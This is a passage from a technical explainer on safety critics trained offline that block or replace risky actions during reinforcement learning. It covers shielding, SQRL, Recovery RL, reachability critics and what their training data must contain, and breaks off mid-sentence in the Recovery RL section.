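# Safety critics trained offline that block risky actions during reinforcement learning

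## What problem does an offline-trained safety critic address?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game) learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Some errors are too harmful to allow. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, and an offline-trained critic is trained before the agent starts work in a place where failures matter. A shield, the rule that checks each action the agent proposes, can then replace any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

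*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, the carton may break, and the robot cannot practise until someone wipes up the milk and puts a carton back. But an untrained robot cannot tell which pushes will tip the carton and which will slide it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) explains that an agent that learns purely from outcomes, without a model of its surroundings, avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) notes that the agent has to fail often enough for repeated updates to link the bad result to the earlier choices that led to it, so one spill is usually not enough.

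A separate offline phase moves these failures to where they do less harm, rather than eliminating them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) lists some options: practice with a human present, practice at low speed, a simulator, or records of past accidents. In one experiment, a four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second in a phase where falls did not matter, then had to learn to walk at 0.4 with the critic blocking risky actions. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, roughly a third as often as without the critic. The experiment ran entirely in simulation, so none of the falls damaged a real robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also uses a simulated quadruped, and reports fewer catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy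 actions and changed terrain, with competitive returns.

### The basic quantities

The standard description of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for the milk robot, its joint positions and a camera image) and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which it chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A value function is the return to expect from a given state under a given policy,

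$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

and if we also fix the first action we get the action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$. "Critic" is the field's ordinary word for a learned estimate of such a function.

Safety adds one more signal, $c_t$, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues restrict themselves to this yes-or-no signal because it is easier to supply than a graded cost. Srinivasan and colleagues make a related point: anyone can see that a robot has fallen, whereas writing down in advance all the conditions that lead to a fall is hard. Both treat a failure as the end of the episode. The safety critic then approximates

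$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^t\, c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, this is the probability that the policy ever fails after taking action $a$. With a smaller value, it is a discounted probability in which later failures count for less, so the estimate can be low even when failure is certain. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, a certain failure in ten steps gives an estimate of 0.35, about the same as a 39% chance of failing on the next step. The estimate also depends on $\pi$, since reaching past the carton may be fine only if the policy moves carefully afterwards.

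The agent's goal is now a constrained Markov decision process, that is, to maximise return subject to a limit on expected failure:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_0,a_0) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is the risk threshold. The formula limits only an average, counted from the start of the episode, and only for the final policy, not for the many worse policies the agent uses while learning. Srinivasan and colleagues want the limit to hold throughout learning. Dalal and colleagues reject a limit on averages for their purposes, because every state that a data centre or robot arm visits has to stay within bounds. A shield partly meets both demands because it applies the threshold to every proposed action at every step.

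### Three forerunners

Separate checkers are older than safety critics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a checker, called a shield, from a safety specification and a coarse model of how the environment can behave, both of which a person writes beforehand. The specification is in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". In their running example, a water tank holds 100 litres, the inflow can reach 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in position for three seconds after it is switched. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it above a level of 93. The agent doesn't have to overflow the tank to learn this limit. The shield can act before the agent's choice, by offering only the safe actions,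 or after it, by overruling an unsafe one.

Shielding works by planning ahead. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and the shield's algorithm rules out every state from which the environment could still force a violation. This requires a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues name as the main downside, though they argue that some such model is unavoidable. The requirement is still an obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer say in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that shielding has seen little use in practice. They wrote software to connect shields to common reinforcement learning tools, but the user still has to specify a model of the environment. It is not obvious how to write such a model for a robot that sees its fridge through a camera.

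Saunders and colleagues used a person in place of the model. Saunders and Sastry watched every frame of an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked actions they had declared catastrophic. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate their decisions and took over. No catastrophes occurred in Pong, where the paddle had to keep away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where the agent was not to shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, the agent still lost lives on the first level, but at a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame instead of 0.005.

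This work had two limits that matter for later research. First, a player could avert all the catastrophes at the last moment, so blocking them never required judging an action by its distant consequences. Second, labelling can take too much human time. Pong needed only 120 labelled catastrophes, which took about four hours because the untrained agent caused one in every 166 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that the same labelling would have taken 110 days with an agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes and caused only one in every 100,000 observations.

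Dalal and colleagues did without both the person and the hand-written model. They assume a measurable safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, and fit a simple prediction of its next value,

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $g$ is a small neural network. A "safety layer" then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted signal within its limit. The training data were 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. After that the prediction stayed fixed, since training it further had brought no benefit. On four simulated tasks, with a ball or a spaceship that had to stay inside a bounded region, there was not one violation in any of ten runs per task. The random episodes had ended whenever the object crossed the boundary, so this too is a case of failures moved and not removed.

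Dalal and colleagues also found that when they collected data by repeating one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer worked worse. The layer's performance depended on how widely they explored while collecting data, which a low prediction error did not prove. The method looks only one step ahead, which they justify by confining themselves to physical systems where an adjustment over one or a few steps is enough. This excludes cases such as a robot already running too fast to stop. The safety critics of 2020 were an attempt to learn from data, as the Blocker and the safety layer do, while also looking many steps ahead, as the computed shield does.

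### Why not penalise failure in the reward?

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails is simpler than using a safety critic, but the agent has to fail before it can learn from the penalty. Even if a few early failures are acceptable, the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between reward and failure and does not specify the desired limit. Practitioners have to find the rate that produces that limit through repeated full training runs, and in reinforcement learning with real failures, each run would involve more of them. Making the coefficient very large does not solve the problem, since according to *CSPO* (2026) this can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

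A common refinement, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the coefficient automatically. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the coefficient as tending to rise when the agent violates the limit and to fall otherwise. This largely solves the tuning problem, but it doesn't prevent the first failures, because the coefficient rises in response to violations.

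Two of the early papers tested penalties on their own tasks. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalised zone near the walls. With every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and in the spaceship tasks the penalty also lowered returns. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. They traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the danger zone no longer sees examples of it, and it gradually loses its aversion as its network keeps changing. With the Blocker in place, the agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode with learning switched on and 0.003 with learning switched off. For a version of the agent that always took its most probable action, switching learning off reduced the rate from 0.079 to zero.

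These algorithms are old, and a modern one might forget less, so I would not rely on the exact rates. But a modern algorithm would still need to fail first. Srinivasan and colleagues combine the two approaches by blocking risky actions and adding the critic's estimate to the objective that the policy optimises.

### Why not learn the whole policy offline?

Past data can train the task policy, the policy that pursues the reward, as well as a critic. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes its safe variants, which maximise return under a limit on expected cost while keeping the new policy close to the policy that collected the data. The agent does not need to explore, and the finished policy can run without a shield.

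When a policy is trained entirely offline, nothing checks it when it is wrong. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such policies are often either unsafe or too cautious, because incomplete data bias the value estimates. A safety critic trained on the same data is affected by the same gaps, but it requires less of the data. The data that Thananjeyan and colleagues use must show ways of failing but need not include any successes at the task, whereas a policy trained entirely offline has to find good behaviour somewhere in its data.

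In practice, people combine offline and online training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a policy offline, deploying it behind a safety layer or with limited authority, and then letting it learn further under strict monitoring. It warns that once the policy collects new data, the system has to meet the safety requirements of any live controller, even if it was first trained offline.

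### What "offline" and "deployment" refer to

"Offline" has two meanings in this literature. In the strict one, the critic learns from a fixed dataset and nobody can go back for more. Thananjeyan and colleagues begin this way, with recorded transitions that include constraint violations. In the looser one, the critic learns before deployment but in live interaction, in a simulator or under supervision, where failures are tolerable. The pre-training of Srinivasan and colleagues is of this kind: the agent goes looking for actions just below the risk threshold, so that the critic gets data where it most needs them. A fixed dataset offers no such opportunity. Some work mixes the two. *CrossSafe* (2026), a safety filter for robots of different builds, starts from 500 recorded trajectories and collects more during training. (When Pranger and Könighofer speak of an "offline" phase they mean computing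 a shield from a model in advance, with no learning from data at all.)

"Deployment" is the stage in which failures matter, and it also covers different situations. The task policy may still be learning, as the milk robot's is. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a task policy for real-world manipulation keeps training after an offline start. A learned model of the environment checks its actions, and a recovery policy takes over to reduce risk when an action fails the check. In other cases, everything is frozen. In *CrossSafe*, a controller proposes an action 25 times a second, and the finished critic evaluates each one.

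Results from one of these settings need not carry over to another. A frozen controller proposes similar kinds of actions from day to day, so developers can test the critic on them beforehand, whereas a learning policy keeps proposing new ones and may drift towards actions unlike those in the critic's training data. Even if both the controller and the critic are frozen, the critic may still be unreliable if it learned from a different policy than the one it has to check. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on data from a policy optimized only for safety, which may never grasp the bag that the robot is supposed to move. At deployment, the critic has to evaluate the actions of a controller that does grasp the bag, and its training data probably include no such actions.

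## How is risk learned from earlier experience?

A safety critic learns from recorded steps, each containing a state, the action the agent took, the state that followed, and whether the agent had failed. Most steps look harmless, including most of those that lead up to a failure, such as a robot falling. Training therefore has to pass the failure signal back from the fall to the earlier actions that made it likely.

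### The critic's equation

Write $I(s)$ for the failure signal (until now $c_t$) and $\gamma$ for the safety discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. The quantity to estimate is still the expected discounted sum of failure signals. If $s$ is itself a failure, the episode ends there and the sum is 1. If it isn't, the first term is 0 and everything else lies at least one step in the future. Counted from the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$, that remainder is a sum of the same kind, so its expected value is $Q(s',a')$. It starts one step later, which multiplies it by $\gamma$. Both cases fit into one line:

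$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The average covers the possible next states and the actions the policy may choose in them. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses a value now in terms of the value one step later. Because an episode contains at most one failure, the solution equals the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps until the failure. Episodes without a failure count as 0.

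Someone who knew all the transition probabilities could solve the equation directly. Srinivasan and colleagues have only samples, so they train a neural network $\hat Q$ to satisfy the equation on recorded steps, by reducing the squared error

$$\Big(\hat Q(s,a) - \big[I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$

The expression in square brackets is the training target. It contains the target network $\bar Q$, a delayed copy of $\hat Q$. If the targets came from $\hat Q$ itself, every update to the network would also shift the targets, and errors could compound. The delayed copy keeps the targets nearly constant for a while.

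Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it lets the critic learn from fragments of episodes. If one recording shows the robot stepping onto a wet tile and stopping there, and another shows it slipping on that tile and falling, the estimated risk of stepping onto the tile rises, even though the first recording contains no fall.

### How far ahead the estimate reaches

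A shield has to keep the agent out of unrecoverable states as well as failures. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. For example, a robot that has leaned past its balance point will fall whatever it does, even though it won't hit the floor for a few more steps. A classifier that predicts whether the next state is a failure would be a simpler design, since it needs only labelled examples and no Bellman equation. But it would allow every action during those steps and raise an alarm only when it was too late to prevent the fall.

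The discount $\gamma$ controls how early the critic warns of danger. If the policy is fixed and the estimates are stored in a table instead of a network, the discount also makes them converge to a single solution, because each pass of the equation reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value.

Srinivasan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.7 by default, with a risk threshold of 0.1. At these values, a certain failure six steps away scores $0.7^6 \approx 0.118$, and the shield blocks the action. A certain failure seven steps away scores 0.082, and the action is allowed. Episodes for their quadruped last up to 500 steps, so the critic's warnings are short-range, and it can prevent a fall only if the robot can still recover about six steps beforehand. A larger $\gamma$ would give earlier warnings but make the estimate depend more on everything the policy does in between,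 which is harder to predict. The team tuned both settings during pre-training, because trying out values on the real task would have caused the failures the critic was meant to prevent.

### Tracking the worst margin

In some tasks the designers can measure more than whether the agent has failed. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the edge of a table, positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has gone over. A reachability critic estimates the smallest margin that the agent will have from now on:

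$$V(s) = \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad V(s) = \min\{g(s),\, V(s')\}.$$

If the robot's distances from the edge are 5, 3, 1 and 4 centimetres as it passes, the value at the start is 1 centimetre. If the robot is going to fall off, the value is negative whether the fall is two steps away or two hundred, whereas the discounted failure probability would differ greatly between the two.

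The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a part of control theory that computes the states from which a controller can keep a system safe even against the worst disturbance. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of the classical computation at six state variables, since its cost grows exponentially with their number. A learned critic avoids that cost, but the recursion above does not determine its answer. An estimate of −100 in every state would satisfy it, because the minimum of −100 and any ordinary margin is −100. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version. For an agent that always takes the safest action, in a world without randomness, it reads

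$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{g(s),\, \max_a V(s')\}.$$

This has a single solution, and later work, such as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), still builds on it. But discounting limits the horizon again. Suppose the agent is certain to fall, and the margin is 1 until it does and −1 afterwards. The value $k$ steps before the fall is then $1 - 2\gamma^k$. This is positive from seven steps out with $\gamma = 0.9$, and from 69 steps out with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a state that is certain to lead to a fall can have the same sign as a safe one. Practitioners usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training to reduce this distortion. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also argues that some discounted versions change the meaning of the value, and proposes one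 intended to preserve it.

Slow learning may do more damage than the discount. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reachability critics for a simulated humanoid robot that random events pushed off balance. With the one-step discounted update, the critic misclassified about 49% of the doomed states as safe. When each target instead used the worst margin over a longer stretch of the recording, 100 steps on average before truncation, the critic misclassified only 0.2%. A one-step version without that discount still misclassified 47%, so the short step seems to be the main cause. Each one-step update carries the danger back by a single step, and training ran for only 2,000 updates. On the real robot, the one-step discounted critic misclassified 45% and the longer-stretch critic 20%. The safety critic's equation also moves one step at a time and presumably has the same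 weakness, although Chen and colleagues tested only reachability critics.

The two kinds of critic are closely related. Ganai and colleagues point out that the competing discounted forms become identical if the only signal is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With that signal, and the largest future value in place of the smallest, they also reduce to the safety critic's equation. The binary signal has an advantage in random environments, because the undiscounted recursion then returns the probability of failure. A recursion over margins returns an average of worst outcomes, which is little use for a strict limit when nearly every state carries some chance of a violation.

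When chance plays no part, the margin has the advantage that zero naturally divides safe states from unsafe ones. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares several learned critics with the exact answer for a very simple system, a point that can only accelerate or brake. The training rule of Srinivasan and colleagues largely found the right safe states, but how well it classified states depended heavily on the chosen threshold. The comparison was visual and covered one toy problem, in a paper that advocates the reachability method, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be on a robot.

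### Whose future behaviour does the estimate describe?

The critic's equation contains the next action $a'$ but doesn't specify which policy chooses it. The estimated risk can depend heavily on that policy, as in an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. In state 1, "slow" reaches the goal and "fast" leads to state 2. In state 2, "slow" returns to state 1, while "fast" fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1.

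Suppose that the agent picks all its future actions by tossing a coin, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average risk in each state. Reaching the goal carries no risk, so "slow" in state 1 scores 0. The equation gives the other three scores:

$$Q(1,\text{fast}) = 0.9\,V_2, \qquad Q(2,\text{slow}) = 0.9\,V_1, \qquad Q(2,\text{fast}) = 0.9\,(0.3 + 0.7\,V_1).$$

Averaging over the coin toss gives $V_1 = 0.45\,V_2$ and $V_2 = 0.135 + 0.765\,V_1$, so $V_1 \approx 0.093$ and $V_2 \approx 0.206$. "Fast" in state 1 scores about 0.185, so a shield with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it.

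Now suppose the shield also checks future actions. "Fast" in state 2 scores at least $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ whatever happens later, so the shield always blocks it. From state 2 the agent can then only go slowly back to state 1. No path leads to a failure any more, so "fast" in state 1 scores 0 and the shield allows it.

| Action | Score if future actions are random | Score if future actions are shielded |
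|---|---|---|
| "slow" in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "fast" in state 1 | 0.185 (blocked) | 0 |
| "slow" in state 2 | 0.083 | 0 |
| "fast" in state 2 | 0.328 (blocked) | 0.27 (blocked) |

Each column is correct for the future it assumes. If the agent will have a shield, a critic trained on the random future raises a false alarm about "fast" in state 1. But the shielded column's 0 for that action holds only if the shield blocks "fast" in state 2. If the critic underestimates the risk of "fast" in state 2 and the shield lets it through, "fast" in state 1 is unsafe too.

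The critic and the shield also affect each other, since the critic's scores determine what the shield blocks, and what the shield blocks changes the scores. This causes no trouble with a threshold of 0.1, but it does with a threshold of 0.3. If the shield blocks "fast" in state 2, that action scores 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the shield should allow it. Once it is allowed, the agent may take it again on later visits, which raises its score to 0.328, so the shield should block it. At this threshold, no set of estimates is consistent with the shield it produces, and retraining the critic on the new behaviour would flip the decision back and forth.

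Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) face a related problem in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, where their method learns a safety value and a task policy together. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the policy's preferred action and abruptly change the safety value, so they cannot show that plain joint updating converges. They update the safety value on a faster schedule than the policy, so it nearly catches up before the policy changes again. They prove convergence for problems small enough for a table of values. For neural networks they offer only experiments, in which training was stable and tests showed almost no violations.

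Another way out is to evaluate every state under a separate backup policy. *RECREG* (2026) trains one to minimise the chance of failure, and lets the task policy act as long as the backup policy could still keep the agent safe enough. In the two-state example, a backup policy that always chooses "slow" gives scores of 0 and 0.27 for the two "fast" actions, and the circle disappears because the backup policy's behaviour does not depend on the threshold. (The critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues instead describes the combined behaviour of the task policy and their recovery policy.)

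*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) makes the critic independent of the policy by having the agent choose among "options", ready-made skills that may each take several steps. The correct risk estimate for a skill does not depend on how the agent chooses between skills, so data from any policy for choosing skills can pre-train the critic. However, the estimate cannot include the risk of what the agent chooses after the skill ends.

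### Pre-training in SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) to estimate an action's risk on the assumption that the safety critic will also block risky actions later. SQRL builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. SAC learns from a store of all the agent's experience, including its clumsy early attempts. A safety critic trained on that whole store would be too pessimistic, because early in training the agent often did something reckless after a cautious step, and the critic would count the resulting fall against the cautious step.

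They therefore keep a second, smaller store for the critic. After the task policy has trained for a while, the agent runs a few complete episodes under the shield, which uses the current critic to block actions. The critic then learns from these recent episodes. To find the borderline actions, the agent draws several candidates and prefers those that score just below the threshold.

Srinivasan and colleagues depart from the theory in their implementation by drawing the next action $a'$ in the training target from the policy without the shield. The appendix explains that the critic rated most actions as likely to fail at the start of training, so it would have rejected most of the safe ones. The critic they tested therefore learned from data collected in shielded episodes, but its targets used unshielded actions. In the example, its scores would probably lie between the two columns and err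 toward false alarms. The gap between implementation and theory should shrink as the task policy learns to avoid risky actions.

During fine-tuning, the phase in which failures count, the agent draws a set of candidate actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It then samples from the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. These actions tended to steady the robot but leave it little chance of earning reward for the rest of the episode. Training also penalizes the policy, by an adjustable amount, for proposing risky actions, so it should need less correction over time. In the published algorithm, the critic stays fixed throughout this phase.

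### The theorem and its assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability within the threshold $\varepsilon$, if four assumptions hold:

- The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$.
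- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
- In every state that is not a failure, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.

They say they make these assumptions for the analysis and not in the experiments. A trained network does not give exact estimates, and full coverage is hard to reconcile with fine-tuning on a new task, which is meant to take the agent into new situations. Exactness also requires that actions have the same effects in both phases. One of the quadruped experiments raised the friction of the feet by 25% between the two phases, so even an exact critic would have become inaccurate.

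The assumption about direct failures does more of the work than it seems to. It means that any action with an immediate danger is dangerous enough to score above the threshold, so the shield blocks it and the agent never fails at all. (Strictly, the proof needs $\gamma$ times the probability to exceed $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an action that fails 12% of the time scores 0.084 and passes a threshold of 0.1.)

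Without that assumption, small risks add up. Suppose that every step carries a 4% chance of failure. An exact critic with $\gamma = 0.7$ gives each step a score of about 0.085, which is below the threshold, yet the agent has an 87% chance of failing within 50 steps. The bound on the discounted probability can therefore hold at every step while the agent is still likely to fail.

The last assumption is meant to exclude dead ends, but they do occur, for example when a robot is already toppling. The assumption is also weaker than the shield's requirement that some action have an estimated risk below the threshold. A one-in-a-hundred chance of staying upright is enough to satisfy the assumption.

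### What the experiments found

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL in three simulated settings with plain SAC and several earlier methods for safe or risk-averse learning. All the methods went through the same two phases, and the main failure counts cover only fine-tuning, when failures were supposed to matter.

In the 2D navigation task, the agent can reach the goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around, and random noise disturbs every movement. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of episodes. On the quadruped, SQRL's 5% rate of falls was about a third of plain SAC's. In the third task, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC earned more reward, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe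 the shielded policy as overly cautious on this task.

Blocking risky actions sometimes also helped the agent learn the task. SAC's reward collapsed repeatedly when the agent tried a new behaviour that ended episodes early. SQRL had fewer such collapses and learned faster on the quadruped.

They also varied the threshold in the navigation task. At 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, consistently over several trials. The threshold gives the user some control over how much risk the agent takes. It applies to a discounted score, so 0.2 does not mean a limit of one fall in five crossings. With the discount of 0.65 that they list for this task, a certain fall four steps ahead scores only 0.18, which is below the threshold.

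A later comparison in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) was less favourable. It gave SQRL and the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues 40,000 steps of recorded data, a mix of safe and unsafe, and did not count the failures in those data. Both methods had about as many unsafe episodes as plain SAC in three of four simulated control tasks, and more than SAC in the fourth.

That comparison is inconclusive because SAC started from a policy that was already safe, and the comparison was made to support the paper's own method, which had no violations. Recorded data also lack the borderline actions that SQRL's pre-training is meant to collect. But many users would have only recorded data, so the original failure rates are a poor guide to what they should expect.

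### What the data have to contain

The critic can be trained without rewards, so data from one task can be used for another, but the data must include failures. If a dataset contains none, $I(s) = 0$ in every record and the equation reduces to $Q(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$, whose solution is zero everywhere. A network that always outputs zero fits such data perfectly and allows every action. For example, records of careful driving show where accidents did not happen, but not whether a cliff or an open field lies just beyond the tyre tracks.

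*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) measures this ambiguity in a small example with $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible forbidden regions. After four demonstrations, 256 possibilities remained when the method used only safe trajectories, and 3 remained when it also used unsafe ones.

A critic can learn from a modest number of failures. *ConBaT* (2023) trained a driving policy's critic on between 21 and 2,131 unsafe trials, and 106 were enough to beat all the methods in the comparison. This result from one driving task may not generalize, and a robot with more ways to fail would presumably need more examples. *SAFER* (2022), which learns safe skills for robotic grasping from labelled data, lists a lack of unsafe examples among its main limitations. If no failures have been recorded and nobody can simulate them, it may be difficult to learn constraints that carry over to new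 situations.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) show in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that, for a given policy, a learned constraint only has to exclude a "critical set" of the state-action pairs that would cause failure, so it need not be accurate everywhere. In the two-state example, it is enough to exclude "fast" in state 2. A few recordings of a robot at the moments when it could still have caught itself would be far more useful than ten thousand of it lying on the floor. This also supports the choice in SQRL to sample near the threshold.

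Outside knowledge can replace examples of failure. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts learning to trajectories that stay within a safe set, so the agent doesn't have to visit unsafe states. However, someone must supply a data-collection policy that stays within that set, which is a strong requirement when nobody yet knows the robot's limits.

Even a dataset with many failures has gaps because, as *V-OCBF* (2025) points out, recorded data are informative only about the actions that the data-collecting policy chose. The target in the critic's equation includes $\bar Q(s',a')$. If the policy under evaluation would choose an $a'$ that was never tried in $s'$, the network has to extrapolate, and its estimate becomes part of the target for the previous step. *V-OCBF* avoids this during training by computing its targets only from actions in the dataset, weighted towards the safer outcomes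 found there. At deployment, however, the shield still has to score whatever action the task policy proposes, even if that action is missing from the dataset.

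## What happens when the critic rejects an action?

When a shield rejects an action, the agent still has to do something at that time step. Even standing still may be a bad choice for a robot in mid-stride. The shield therefore needs a rule for choosing a substitute action, and that rule affects what the task policy learns and how often the agent fails.

Suppose the milk robot proposes to push the carton at 9 centimetres per second and the critic accepts only speeds up to 4. The shield could draw new speeds from the task policy until one passes. It could draw a batch and take the speed with the lowest estimated risk, which would probably be close to zero. It could cut the speed to 4, the nearest allowed speed. Or it could hand control to a recovery policy, which might pull the arm back.

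### Four replacement rules

If the agent has a short fixed list of actions, the shield can score them all and mask (remove) those above the threshold. This isn't possible for an action such as setting a speed, which can take infinitely many values, so Srinivasan and colleagues sample candidates from the task policy and mask the risky ones. This works poorly when the policy gives risky actions most of its probability. If only 1% of the probability lies on acceptable actions, there is a 37% chance that 100 draws contain none of them. When every draw is rejected, it is therefore unclear whether no acceptable action exists or the policy just rarely generates one.

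Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated risk always produces an action, but it favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 candidates all have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be around 0.05, well under a threshold of 0.1. A real critic makes similar errors on similar actions, so the effect would be smaller. Redrawing until an action passes has the same weakness.

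Projection solves a small optimization problem,

$$\min_{a'} \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a') \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},$$

which changes the proposed action as little as possible. The solution usually lies right at the threshold, where a slight underestimate of risk is enough to make it unsafe. Projection also needs a distance between actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a discrete set of actions may not have one: in a video game, "fire" is no nearer to "left" than to "right". Finally, there may be several nearest actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, avoid this by assuming that the allowed set is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. A neural network's threshold need not produce such a set.

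| Rule | What the agent does instead | If no action passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or resample | Another action from the task policy that passes the check | There is nothing to choose, so the shield needs a fallback |
| Take the least risky sample | The candidate with the lowest estimated risk | It acts anyway, above the threshold |
| Project | The allowed action nearest to the proposed one | The optimization problem has no solution |
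| Hand over | Whatever the recovery policy chooses | The recovery policy acts anyway |

A shield built on a correct model can ensure that some action always passes. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, the check accepts an action only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action. An agent that starts in a verified state therefore has a safe option at every step. Their check may reject safe actions, but it never passes one that is too risky. A learned critic offers neither guarantee. Underestimating the risk of one action can bring the robot into a state where every action is too risky, and overestimating the risk of a few can lead the critic to reject every action in an ordinary state.

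Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. Their replacement method substituted either a random safe action or a failsafe controller's action for the rejected one. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement had the best average performance across five learning algorithms. The researchers computed the safe sets from a known model, so the comparison shows how well agents learn under each method but not which method works best when the critic is wrong.

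### Recovery RL

When the critic rejects an action, Recovery RL switches from a task policy trained only for reward to a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that a single policy trained for both learns poorly, because exploring and avoiding violations often conflict.

The method starts with data of deliberate violations. For the navigation tasks, the agent was placed at random points and steered into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a robot had to lift a red block without toppling any of the blocks. Its gripper was guided towards the red block, and random noise was added to its movements once it was close, which made toppling likely. The datasets contained between 6,000 and 20,000 transitions. The share of violating states varied widely, with 363 out of 20,000 in the block task and 3,466 out of 20,000 in a maze that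 the agent saw only as images.

They trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on these data before deployment. The task policy, which uses soft actor-critic, learned mostly during deployment, with some help from demonstrations in the block tasks. At each step the shield applies the rule

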